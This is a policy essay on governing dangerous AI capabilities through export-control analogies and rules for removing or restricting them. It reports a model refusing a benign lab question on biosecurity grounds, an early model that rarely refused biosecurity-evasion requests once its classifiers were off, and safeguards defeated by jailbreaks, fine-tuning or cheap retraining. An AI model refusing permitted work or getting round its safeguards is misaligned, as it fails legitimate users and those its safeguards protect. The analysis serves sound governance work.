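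A model can also help a reader with a step in a paper that is unclear or fails in the laboratory, which would otherwise take training or an experienced colleague. It can explain the step, adapt it to the equipment at hand and suggest what went wrong. This undermines the board's fourth feature, which depends on how much extra information and skill an attacker would need. A paper that was safe to publish in 2012 because only specialists could use it may be more dangerous once a novice can ask a model for help.

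Reviewers who look at one manuscript at a time will miss dangers that come from combining several sources. *From capability uplift to capability governance*, an August 2026 article, recommends asking whether joining data, models and other tools produces new speed, scale, access or autonomy. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's knowledge is harmless just because every document it was trained on was safe to publish.

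## How export controls sort technology into tiers

The Dutch government demanded an export licence for the H5N1 paper under a system that governments built mainly to control goods. Officials use this system to decide which foreign buyers may have technology with both civilian and military uses. They withhold a few items from almost everyone and license many others case by case. They have decades of experience with this choice, which is much like the one AI developers now face.

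### How a control list works

Vaccine factories grow microbes in tanks called fermenters, and a biological weapons programme would need them too. The US Commerce Control List covers sealed fermenters that hold 20 litres or more. This volume threshold, the entry's technical parameter, is much easier to apply than a classifier for dangerous biology requests, because any two inspectors will agree on the size of a tank.

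Each entry also gives a reason for control, in this case chemical and biological weapons. The exporter looks up that reason and the destination in a chart of countries. Fermenters can be exported without a licence to members of the Australia Group, governments that coordinate their controls in this field, but exports to most other destinations need one. A licence exception can lift the requirement for some transactions, such as sending a replacement part.

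Some licence requirements apply even to products that are not on the list. Exporters need a licence to sell to companies and organisations that the government names, even for goods anyone else could buy without one. An exporter who knows that a buyer will use a product for biological weapons also needs a licence, even for a 15-litre fermenter. Lawfare explains that officials can require a single company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

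### The missile regime's two categories

The Missile Technology Control Regime has the clearest tiers. The G7 countries started it in 1987, and it now has 35 member governments. It is an understanding rather than a treaty, and each member applies the rules through its own laws.

Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with major subsystems such as rocket stages. The founders chose 500 kg as the rough weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and 300 km as a distance that matters strategically even in a compact region. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. They allow rare exceptions if the buyer's government gives binding assurances, but they never export factories for making Category I items.

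Category II covers less sensitive items, including many dual-use parts and materials, and complete rockets that reach 300 km only with a smaller load. Members review these exports case by case, considering the buyer and whether the item could end up in a missile that carries weapons of mass destruction.

An item stays in Category I even if its purpose is peaceful, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can usually deliver a warhead too. The regime also considers what an owner could make a rocket do, so a missile whose maker says it carries 300 kg for 450 km still belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km.

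Fixed parameters can become outdated. The founders were thinking of cruise missiles when they included unmanned aircraft, but large surveillance drones later met the same criteria. In 2020, the United States announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 km/h as Category II. China, which is not a member, was already selling similar drones.

### A missile-style list for models

Governments have not agreed on a comparable list for AI capabilities. The table gives a rough translation.

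| Missile regime | Possible counterpart for AI models |
| --- | --- |
| Range and payload in their most dangerous combination | Performance on dangerous tasks after testers strip the refusals and fine-tune the model |
| Category I: complete systems, strong presumption of denial | Weights of a model that can carry out a whole attack or help experts create a new kind of weapon |
| Category II: components, case-by-case review | Weights of a model that helps with some steps of an attack and has many legitimate uses |
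| Production facilities: no exports | The means of building or restoring the capability, such as restricted data on dangerous pathogens |

Category I does not stop members from owning the missiles it covers. An equivalent tier for AI models would stop a developer from handing over the weights, but would not require the developer to remove the capability. Removing it could still move a model into a lower tier if the capability was hard enough to recover, just as a manufacturer can stay out of Category I by building a smaller rocket.

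Measuring a model's capability would be the hardest part. A rocket's physical design determines its range, but a better fine-tuning method could move a model up a tier after it had left the country.

### Encryption with the strength taken out

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. Software companies could easily export their products only if they used short secret keys, usually of 40 bits. A key of n bits has $2^n$ possible values, and an eavesdropper can try them all:

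$$2^{40} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{12} \qquad 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

A computer that tests a billion keys a second would try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but trying every 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser of the time, offered 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995, a researcher in France used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to break a message protected by the export version in eight days.

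Some later export browsers contained strong encryption but kept it locked unless the user connected to a bank or another approved site. The browser makers had only suppressed the capability, so users could unlock it everywhere by downloading Fortify, a small, free Australian program.

The controls also hurt American companies, because foreign competitors could sell stronger products. In January 2000, the US government let companies export most mass-market encryption with keys of any length under a licence exception, after a single technical review. People who posted encryption source code on the internet only had to notify the government. The government had largely stopped limiting the strength of exported encryption and instead set conditions that exporters had to meet.

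The weak versions stayed in use long after the policy ended because many web servers kept supporting them so that old browsers could connect. In March 2015, researchers announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a server could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then sent a weak 512-bit key, which a bug made several modern browsers accept even though they had not requested it. Breaking such a key took several hours and about $100 of rented computing. Many servers each reused one key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

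Logjam, which researchers announced two months later, used a similar trick against another way of agreeing on keys, but it exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Most of the vulnerable servers relied on the same few 512-bit prime numbers. After about a week of calculation for one of these primes, the researchers needed only about a minute to break each connection that used it. They found that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

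This is a precedent for shipping a product with a capability removed, but not a close one. The missing capability protected users, so its absence harmed them directly, and the flaws eventually affected Americans too. Nobody becomes less secure because a model in another country lacks knowledge of virology. Barez and colleagues worry about a closer parallel, a coding assistant with too little knowledge of vulnerabilities to avoid them. The insecure code it writes could stay in use for years after the developer changes its policy.

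FREAK and Logjam also exploited the step at which browser and server choose between weak and strong encryption, and did not break the strong encryption. A hosted service that gives some users a full model and others a filtered one has a similar step, and its developer has to protect that step as carefully as the models.

### The US control on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration added AI model weights to the US export control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to anyone in any country. The bureau argued that exports increase the risk of theft or diversion even when the recipient is a trustworthy company in an allied country.

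The entry applied to closed models trained with at least $10^{26}$ operations. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, officials would by default deny licences for most destinations and approve them for listed allies such as Australia and Canada. Under an exception in the regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), companies headquartered in the allied countries could receive weights without applying for a licence if they stored them securely and outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covered weights that foreign developers had trained on US-controlled chips.

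The tiers resemble those of the missile regime, but they depend on the destination rather than on what a model can do. The bureau justified the control partly by the danger that a model could guide non-experts through making chemical or biological weapons. Training compute is a poor measure of that danger. At about six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 500 billion parameters reaches the threshold after about 33 trillion tokens:

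$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{11}) \times (3.3 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{26}$$

The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained used less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold amount of compute, so the control would not have covered it with or without viral data. A developer that filtered all virology out of a very large language model would still have needed a licence, because filtering hardly changes the amount of compute used in training. The threshold was easy to check, but it gave developers no reason to remove dangerous data.

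The control did not cover open-weight models, as the law firm King & Spalding noted. The threshold could also be raised as open models improved, so that weaker closed models would not be controlled.

The control never took practical effect. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The entry for model weights stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when the bureau's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), removed it.

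### A licence to use a hosted model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government was concerned about a possible way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic described the problem as narrow, but it could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

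Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted. On June 26, the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For a few days, selected organisations that defend critical infrastructure could use Mythos 5, while the public had no access even to Fable 5, which has more safeguards. The government had in effect set up a trusted-access programme, in which access depended more on who the user was than on the model's safeguards.

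On June 30, the department withdrew the requirement for both models after reassessing the risk of diversion, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. The bureau's head later told Congress that the order had not had an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The letter's legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given the department explicit power over remote access, which suggests that its drafters thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

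The department could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to many questions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not enough. Under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the form a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though someone could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

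The R Street Institute, an American think tank, objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a strong objection to controls on weights that anyone can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's own computers. Anthropic was able to cut off access the same day, but it lacked a quick way to check who its users were.

No entry on the US list now covers model weights. The department can still send letters to individual companies, as it does fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could also publish technical criteria for models in a holding category on the list, so developers would at least know in advance what requires a licence.

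The November rule puts the main control back on hardware. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. This may limit who can train a dangerous model, but it does not determine who may use an existing capability.

### China's draft list

China also has two tiers for technology exports, prohibited and restricted. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 14 technologies to the prohibited tier and 26 to the restricted tier, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Of the 40, 23 concern AI. The prohibited technologies would include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

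These prohibitions depend on a model's training data and customers, so they protect state secrets more than they prevent misuse. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry also gave misuse as a reason for the controls, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

China's draft covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The June letter to Anthropic controlled the kind of access that China would leave unrestricted. China's distinction makes more sense for preventing misuse, because the policy layer still works on a hosted service. But it relies on each company's own safeguards to protect foreign users and their potential victims. It also lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep selling their services abroad.

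The proposed controls do not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. New open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. On October 22, an account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

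### Exempting what is already public

US export rules have a similar exemption for published technology and software, which Harvard Law Review links to the constitutional protection of free speech. The exemption can produce odd results, as it did with encryption. In 1995, MIT Press printed the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book. Anyone could legally take the book abroad and scan it, while exporting the same code on a disk required a licence. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code of this kind was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the decision to rehear the case.

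Export controls exempt weights that are already public. Anyone can download a copy, so a licence requirement would mainly burden companies that obey the law, and one more copy adds almost no risk.

The exemption for published weights is much harder to defend when nobody has published the weights yet. Under the January 2025 rule, an American company would have needed a licence to send a controlled model to one secure data centre in Brazil, but it could have posted the same weights online without one, even though publication is the one form of distribution that a developer can never reverse.

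Companies with the strongest closed models have commercial reasons not to give them away, so the gap may have mattered little in 2025. It matters more now that the best open models are only months behind. If an open model with the same abilities appeared within a year, even a perfectly enforced control on closed weights would delay a foreign buyer only until then.

A government can exempt public material and still set conditions for publishing something new. The American encryption rules of 2000 required people who posted source code to notify the government, but gave officials no power to stop a release. China's approach could give officials that power. Requiring a licence for first publication could prevent a dangerous release, but officials could also use the requirement to suppress research they dislike. The requirement might be unconstitutional in the United States, although the free-speech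 argument is weaker for model weights than for source code, because people read source code to learn from it and can hardly read weights.

Such a condition also binds only developers within the government's jurisdiction. Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so China's registration requirement covers more of them than an American licence would.

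## Decision rules tested on five cases

Export officials can look up whether a sale needs a licence by product and destination, but AI developers have no similar list for deciding whether to remove a capability or restrict its use. Researchers and companies have proposed general rules instead. Four rules cover most of the proposals: forbid some capabilities in every context, restrict by default, choose based on how the model is distributed, and combine every kind of safeguard.

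### Hard limits

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that some capabilities, such as giving detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, should be off limits no matter who asks or why. They reason that a model trained to refuse requests based on human values has to judge each request by its context, since a question that suits a classroom may be dangerous elsewhere. But the user supplies most of the context and can invent it, and attackers often present harmful requests as educational. A model that would help a teacher will therefore probably also help someone who poses convincingly as one.

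The conclusion also depends on the premise that no legitimate use of the capability is worth this risk. That is plausible for step-by-step help with making a virus deadlier, but much less so for virology in general. A hard limit can be met without removing the capability. Siddiqui and colleagues count both inhibiting and erasing a capability as control, so a filter that blocks a request from every user would satisfy the rule.

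Trusted access is the main challenge to this argument, because it lets developers judge context by evidence from outside the conversation. A defender of hard limits can reply that such evidence does not reveal anyone's intentions, and that attackers can take over approved accounts. This is a good reply for a few extreme behaviours, but it gets weaker as the limits widen and shut out more people doing defensive work. Siddiqui and colleagues themselves conjecture that controlling capabilities, rather than alignment, causes most of the performance loss from safety training. If they are right, developers have a good reason to keep the list of hard limits short.

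### Restriction by default

The large developers' frameworks imply a different rule, which is to keep the capability but restrict its use and protect the weights. The usual reason, given by the Frontier Model Forum, is that removing all dual-use biology and cybersecurity from the training data would make a model far less useful in science, medicine and security.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, turn a similar idea into an explicit rule that the more capable, autonomous and potentially harmful a system is, the narrower and more conditional access to it should be. They sort systems into three tiers, for learning, exploration and frontier work. Anyone could download a learning model, but only vetted organisations could use a frontier model, and its weights would never be public. Regulators or an independent body would rate each system on four criteria: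 its capability, its autonomy, the field it serves, and its declared use and safety record. The system would go into the highest tier it reached on any of the four, so a developer could not get a strong hacking model into the open tier by calling it a teaching aid.

This version gives developers only a limited reward for removing a capability. Dangerous-capability tests should count most toward a model's rating, but training compute sets a minimum. A very large model might therefore stay in the frontier tier even if its developer had filtered out all the dangerous biology.

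The weakness of restriction is that the model still has the whole capability when a safeguard fails. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats a hosted model's safeguards. With the paper's example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers need a lot of help over a long period. A developer that responds within one month therefore keeps the risk below that level. Clymer and colleagues admit that this kind of argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. The argument also doesn't cover stolen weights.

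### Letting distribution decide

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), produced jointly by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, starts from what a developer can still control after release. Developers cannot enforce filters and account rules once a model's weights are published, so the framework moves much of the work to earlier stages, especially the filtering of training data. It also sets a lower threshold of dangerous ability for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and bases the assessment on what a well-resourced attacker could train the model to do. One such attacker may be enough, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards and publish a version that ordinary users can download.

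Under this framework, a developer publishes the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable even for modified versions of the model. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer releases the model in stages or to approved users. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release.

Thinking Machines Lab's shorter rule is to "choose the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. With good enough evidence, this rule could allow public weights even for a frontier model, which Toh and Jain rule out. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights.

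Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, questions whether keeping weights private mainly holds back attackers. A state agency or criminal group may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model, while defenders with few resources have to wait. In Commey's model, each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it still has none after t years is

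$$P(\text{no substitute}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, there is a 39% chance that the attackers still lack a substitute and a 50% chance that the defenders do. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it would therefore add more to the defenders' abilities than to the attackers'.

These rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should publish. Publication also equips opportunists who would never have found a substitute, and nobody can recall published weights. The objection still matters because a developer that withholds a model may protect people less than it expects if it doesn't also get the model to defenders.

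### Using every layer

Siddiqui and colleagues also argue that no single kind of control is enough, so developers should combine controls on the data, the weights and the running system. The Forum reports that developers typically use several safeguards together.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example of one layer of safeguards making up for another. With the biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the OpenAI model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused them all. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request, so the classifiers would have compensated for the fault in the trained refusals.

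Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that safeguards do not fail independently and that their false refusals add up, so combining layers helps less than people might expect. A second layer is still useful if it blocks anything that the first lets through, but a developer has to test the whole combination rather than multiply the separate failure rates.

### Adding up the expected harm

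The four rules give different weight to severity, recovery cost and legitimate use. A simple calculation puts these on one scale:

$$\text{cost} = n\,q\,u\,D + L$$

As before, n is the number of serious misuse attempts each year and u is the uplift. q is now the failure rate of whichever treatment the developer chooses. D is the size of the harm, and L is the benefit lost to legitimate users, in the same units as D.

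Suppose a developer hosts a model that could help cause an epidemic. All numbers here are invented. Attackers make 50 attempts a year, u is 0.1%, and an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. Restriction fails 4% of the time and removal 1%. By hindering medical research, restriction causes 20 deaths a year and removal causes 300. The table gives expected deaths per year, first from misuse and then from lost research. In the two rows on public weights, "restriction" means publishing the model with safeguards that attackers can discard.

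| Invented situation | Restriction | Removal | Better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting values | 200 + 20 = 220 | 50 + 300 = 350 | Restriction |
| Epidemic would kill 1 million | 2,000 + 20 = 2,020 | 500 + 300 = 800 | Removal |
| Same, but attackers recover the capability easily, so removal fails 4% of the time | 2,000 + 20 = 2,020 | 2,000 + 300 = 2,300 | Restriction |
| Starting values, but one sixth of the legitimate use | 200 + 3 = 203 | 50 + 50 = 100 | Removal |
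| Public weights, costly recovery (removal fails 30% of the time) | 5,000 + 0 = 5,000 | 1,500 + 300 = 1,800 | Removal |
| Public weights, cheap recovery (removal fails 95% of the time) | 5,000 + 0 = 5,000 | 4,750 + 300 = 5,050 | Neither; keep the weights private |

At the starting values, removal is the better choice if an epidemic would kill more than about 187,000 people. If the epidemic would kill a million, removal is better only if its failure rate is below about 3.4%.

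The calculation also gives a reason not to use every layer in every case. At the starting values, adding removal to restriction could prevent at most 200 deaths from misuse but would cause at least 280 more deaths through lost research. If an epidemic would kill a million people, using both is probably best. Adding restriction to removal could then prevent up to 500 deaths, and it would probably cause few deaths through lost research because removal has already taken away most of the research benefit.

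Clymer and colleagues published a more detailed version of the harm side. They estimate the risk as

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

Here, a is the number of attempts, p(t) is the chance of success for an attacker who invests time t, and $f_T$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The model's contribution is the difference between R with the safeguarded model and R with no model.

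In this version, safeguards work by delaying attackers. If an attacker would need 20 days with an unguarded model and another 40 to get around the safeguards, they reach the same chance of success only on day 60, and many would have given up by then. For novices, the group Clymer and colleagues study, this is more realistic than a single failure rate. But their formula leaves out the benefit that legitimate users lose, so a developer can use it to judge whether safeguards are strong enough, but not whether they are worth that loss.

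### Why the inputs are uncertain

Nobody can estimate these numbers from the historical record, because the catastrophes are so rare. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts about human-caused epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. The chance of a decade without such an epidemic is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence about which rate was right.

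Testing a model's abilities does not solve the problem either. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the relationship between capability and risk is too complex to calculate one directly from the other, so the method relies on experts to estimate it. Experts' forecasts have a mixed record. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

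Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a later test, a randomised trial of how language models affect laboratory skills. Superforecasters, who have good records in forecasting tournaments, predicted the result better than biosecurity or virology experts did. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak. They also thought an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, so a laboratory result is a poor direct estimate of u.

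The failure rate q is no easier to estimate. The median expert in the survey thought the annual risk would rise to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fall to 0.4% with protection against jailbreaks and mandatory screening of DNA orders. This suggests that the two measures together could prevent most of the added risk, but the forecast does not separate the effect of the model's own safeguards from that of DNA screening.

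Uncertain inputs can easily reverse the answer. Commey compared four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, while varying thirteen inputs. Each policy came out best for some inputs, and how often depended strongly on the ranges Commey chose. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the points where a decision changes. In the invented example, the developer only needs to judge whether the death toll would be above or below 187,000.

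### The rules applied

The table gives the treatment that each rule most naturally recommends for five behaviours.

| Behaviour | Hard limits | Restrict by default | Distribution decides | Every layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pathogen enhancement | Block for everyone | Block, with exceptions for vetted researchers | Restrict if hosted; filter the training data if open | Filter the most dangerous material and restrict the rest |
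| Software exploitation | Suitable for very few acts, if any | Give vetted defenders more access | Restrict if hosted; keep the weights private if removal fails | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks and monitoring |
| Sexual imagery of children | Block for everyone | Block, with almost no exceptions | Block if hosted; separate the concepts in the training data if open | Cleaner data and strict filters |
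| Abusive language | Not suitable | Adjust by product and context | Filter the training data if open | Filtered data, further training and output filters |
| Viral protein design in open models | Impossible to enforce after publication | Host the model for vetted users | Filter out viral data, then publish | Filtered data, controls on new data and screening of DNA orders |

All four rules would stop an anonymous user from getting detailed help with enhancing a pathogen. They lead to different decisions about a vaccine researcher who has passed every check. A narrow hard limit seems right for instructions that would make a human virus deadlier or more transmissible, because a single misuse could be catastrophic. Restricting access, with exceptions for vetted users, is better for the rest of virology.

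Broad blocks can hinder legitimate research without stopping attackers. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about breaking open human cells in patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused it on biosecurity grounds, but all the open-weight models tested answered it. An expert gave the best of their answers 85% and an answer from the earlier Opus 5 75%. One question is weak evidence of the models' general quality, but an attacker refused by Opus 5.5 could have used the same open models.

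Removable modules might let developers remove a capability from the public version of a model while keeping it for researchers. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies this idea to models that send each piece of text to a few of many specialised parts, called experts. It deletes the experts with hazardous knowledge from the public version. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (2026) instead sets each user's privileges within a single set of weights. Its guarantees hold only for users who cannot access those weights. They also hold only on average, which is not very reassuring when a single failure could cause an epidemic.

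Software exploitation is the most difficult case for hard limits because defenders need the same skills as attackers. Removal also looks impractical. Proud and Fram looked for a method that a developer could apply after a test reveals a dangerous capability, that would resist attempts to restore that capability, and that would leave useful skills intact. None of the methods they tested on harmless stand-in capabilities, including running code, met all three requirements.

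For a hosted model, the other three rules therefore lead to roughly what OpenAI did with Astra, which was to release it broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted users. The three rules differ on open weights. Restriction by default would keep the weights private, while the distribution rule allows publishing them if even modified versions pose an acceptable risk.

Tse and colleagues present the staged release of GLM-5.3 as a good example, but their endorsement is weak evidence because Z.ai, which released the model, helped write the framework. Commey's objection is strongest in cybersecurity, where early access helps defenders most. A developer that keeps its weights private should therefore quickly give many defenders access.

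The rules give the most similar results for sexual imagery of children. There are so few legitimate users that L is close to zero, and a hard limit sacrifices very little. Enforcing that limit is difficult. Siddiqui and colleagues think system controls are best suited to outputs that a model produces by combining separate concepts, here children and sex, but those controls stop working once the model is published. A developer that wants to publish an image model therefore has to keep one of the two subjects almost completely out of the training data, and should not publish the model if it can't.

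A hard limit on abusive language would be a mistake, because novelists, historians and content moderators all have reasons to use it, and one failure usually does limited harm. The distribution rule also works poorly here if a developer applies it mechanically. It favours filtering the training data of open models, but in Li and colleagues' experiments, a model that had seen some abusive text was easier to make polite afterwards. Using every layer has the same problem, since data filtering is one of the layers. Developers would probably do better to train the model toward civil behaviour and let each product set its own filters. People who run an open model could still undo these measures, but the harm is small enough to accept.

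Viral protein design seems at first to suit the distribution rule best. The models usually have open weights, and removing viral proteins from the training data barely affects their other uses. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used such filtering to justify publishing weights.

Anyone with a model's weights can teach it a capability it never learned, although Tse and colleagues are right that nobody can reactivate such a capability. Teaching the missing capability to the largest protein model in Maiwald and colleagues' study took less than $100 of computing and sequences that anyone can download. A developer should therefore ask whether it would publish the unfiltered model. If so, the filter is a useful extra obstacle for people who do not know how to fine-tune. If not, it should not publish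 the filtered model either, because the filter is so cheap to undo, and should instead host the full model for vetted researchers. The answer could be different if the missing knowledge came from unpublished experiments.
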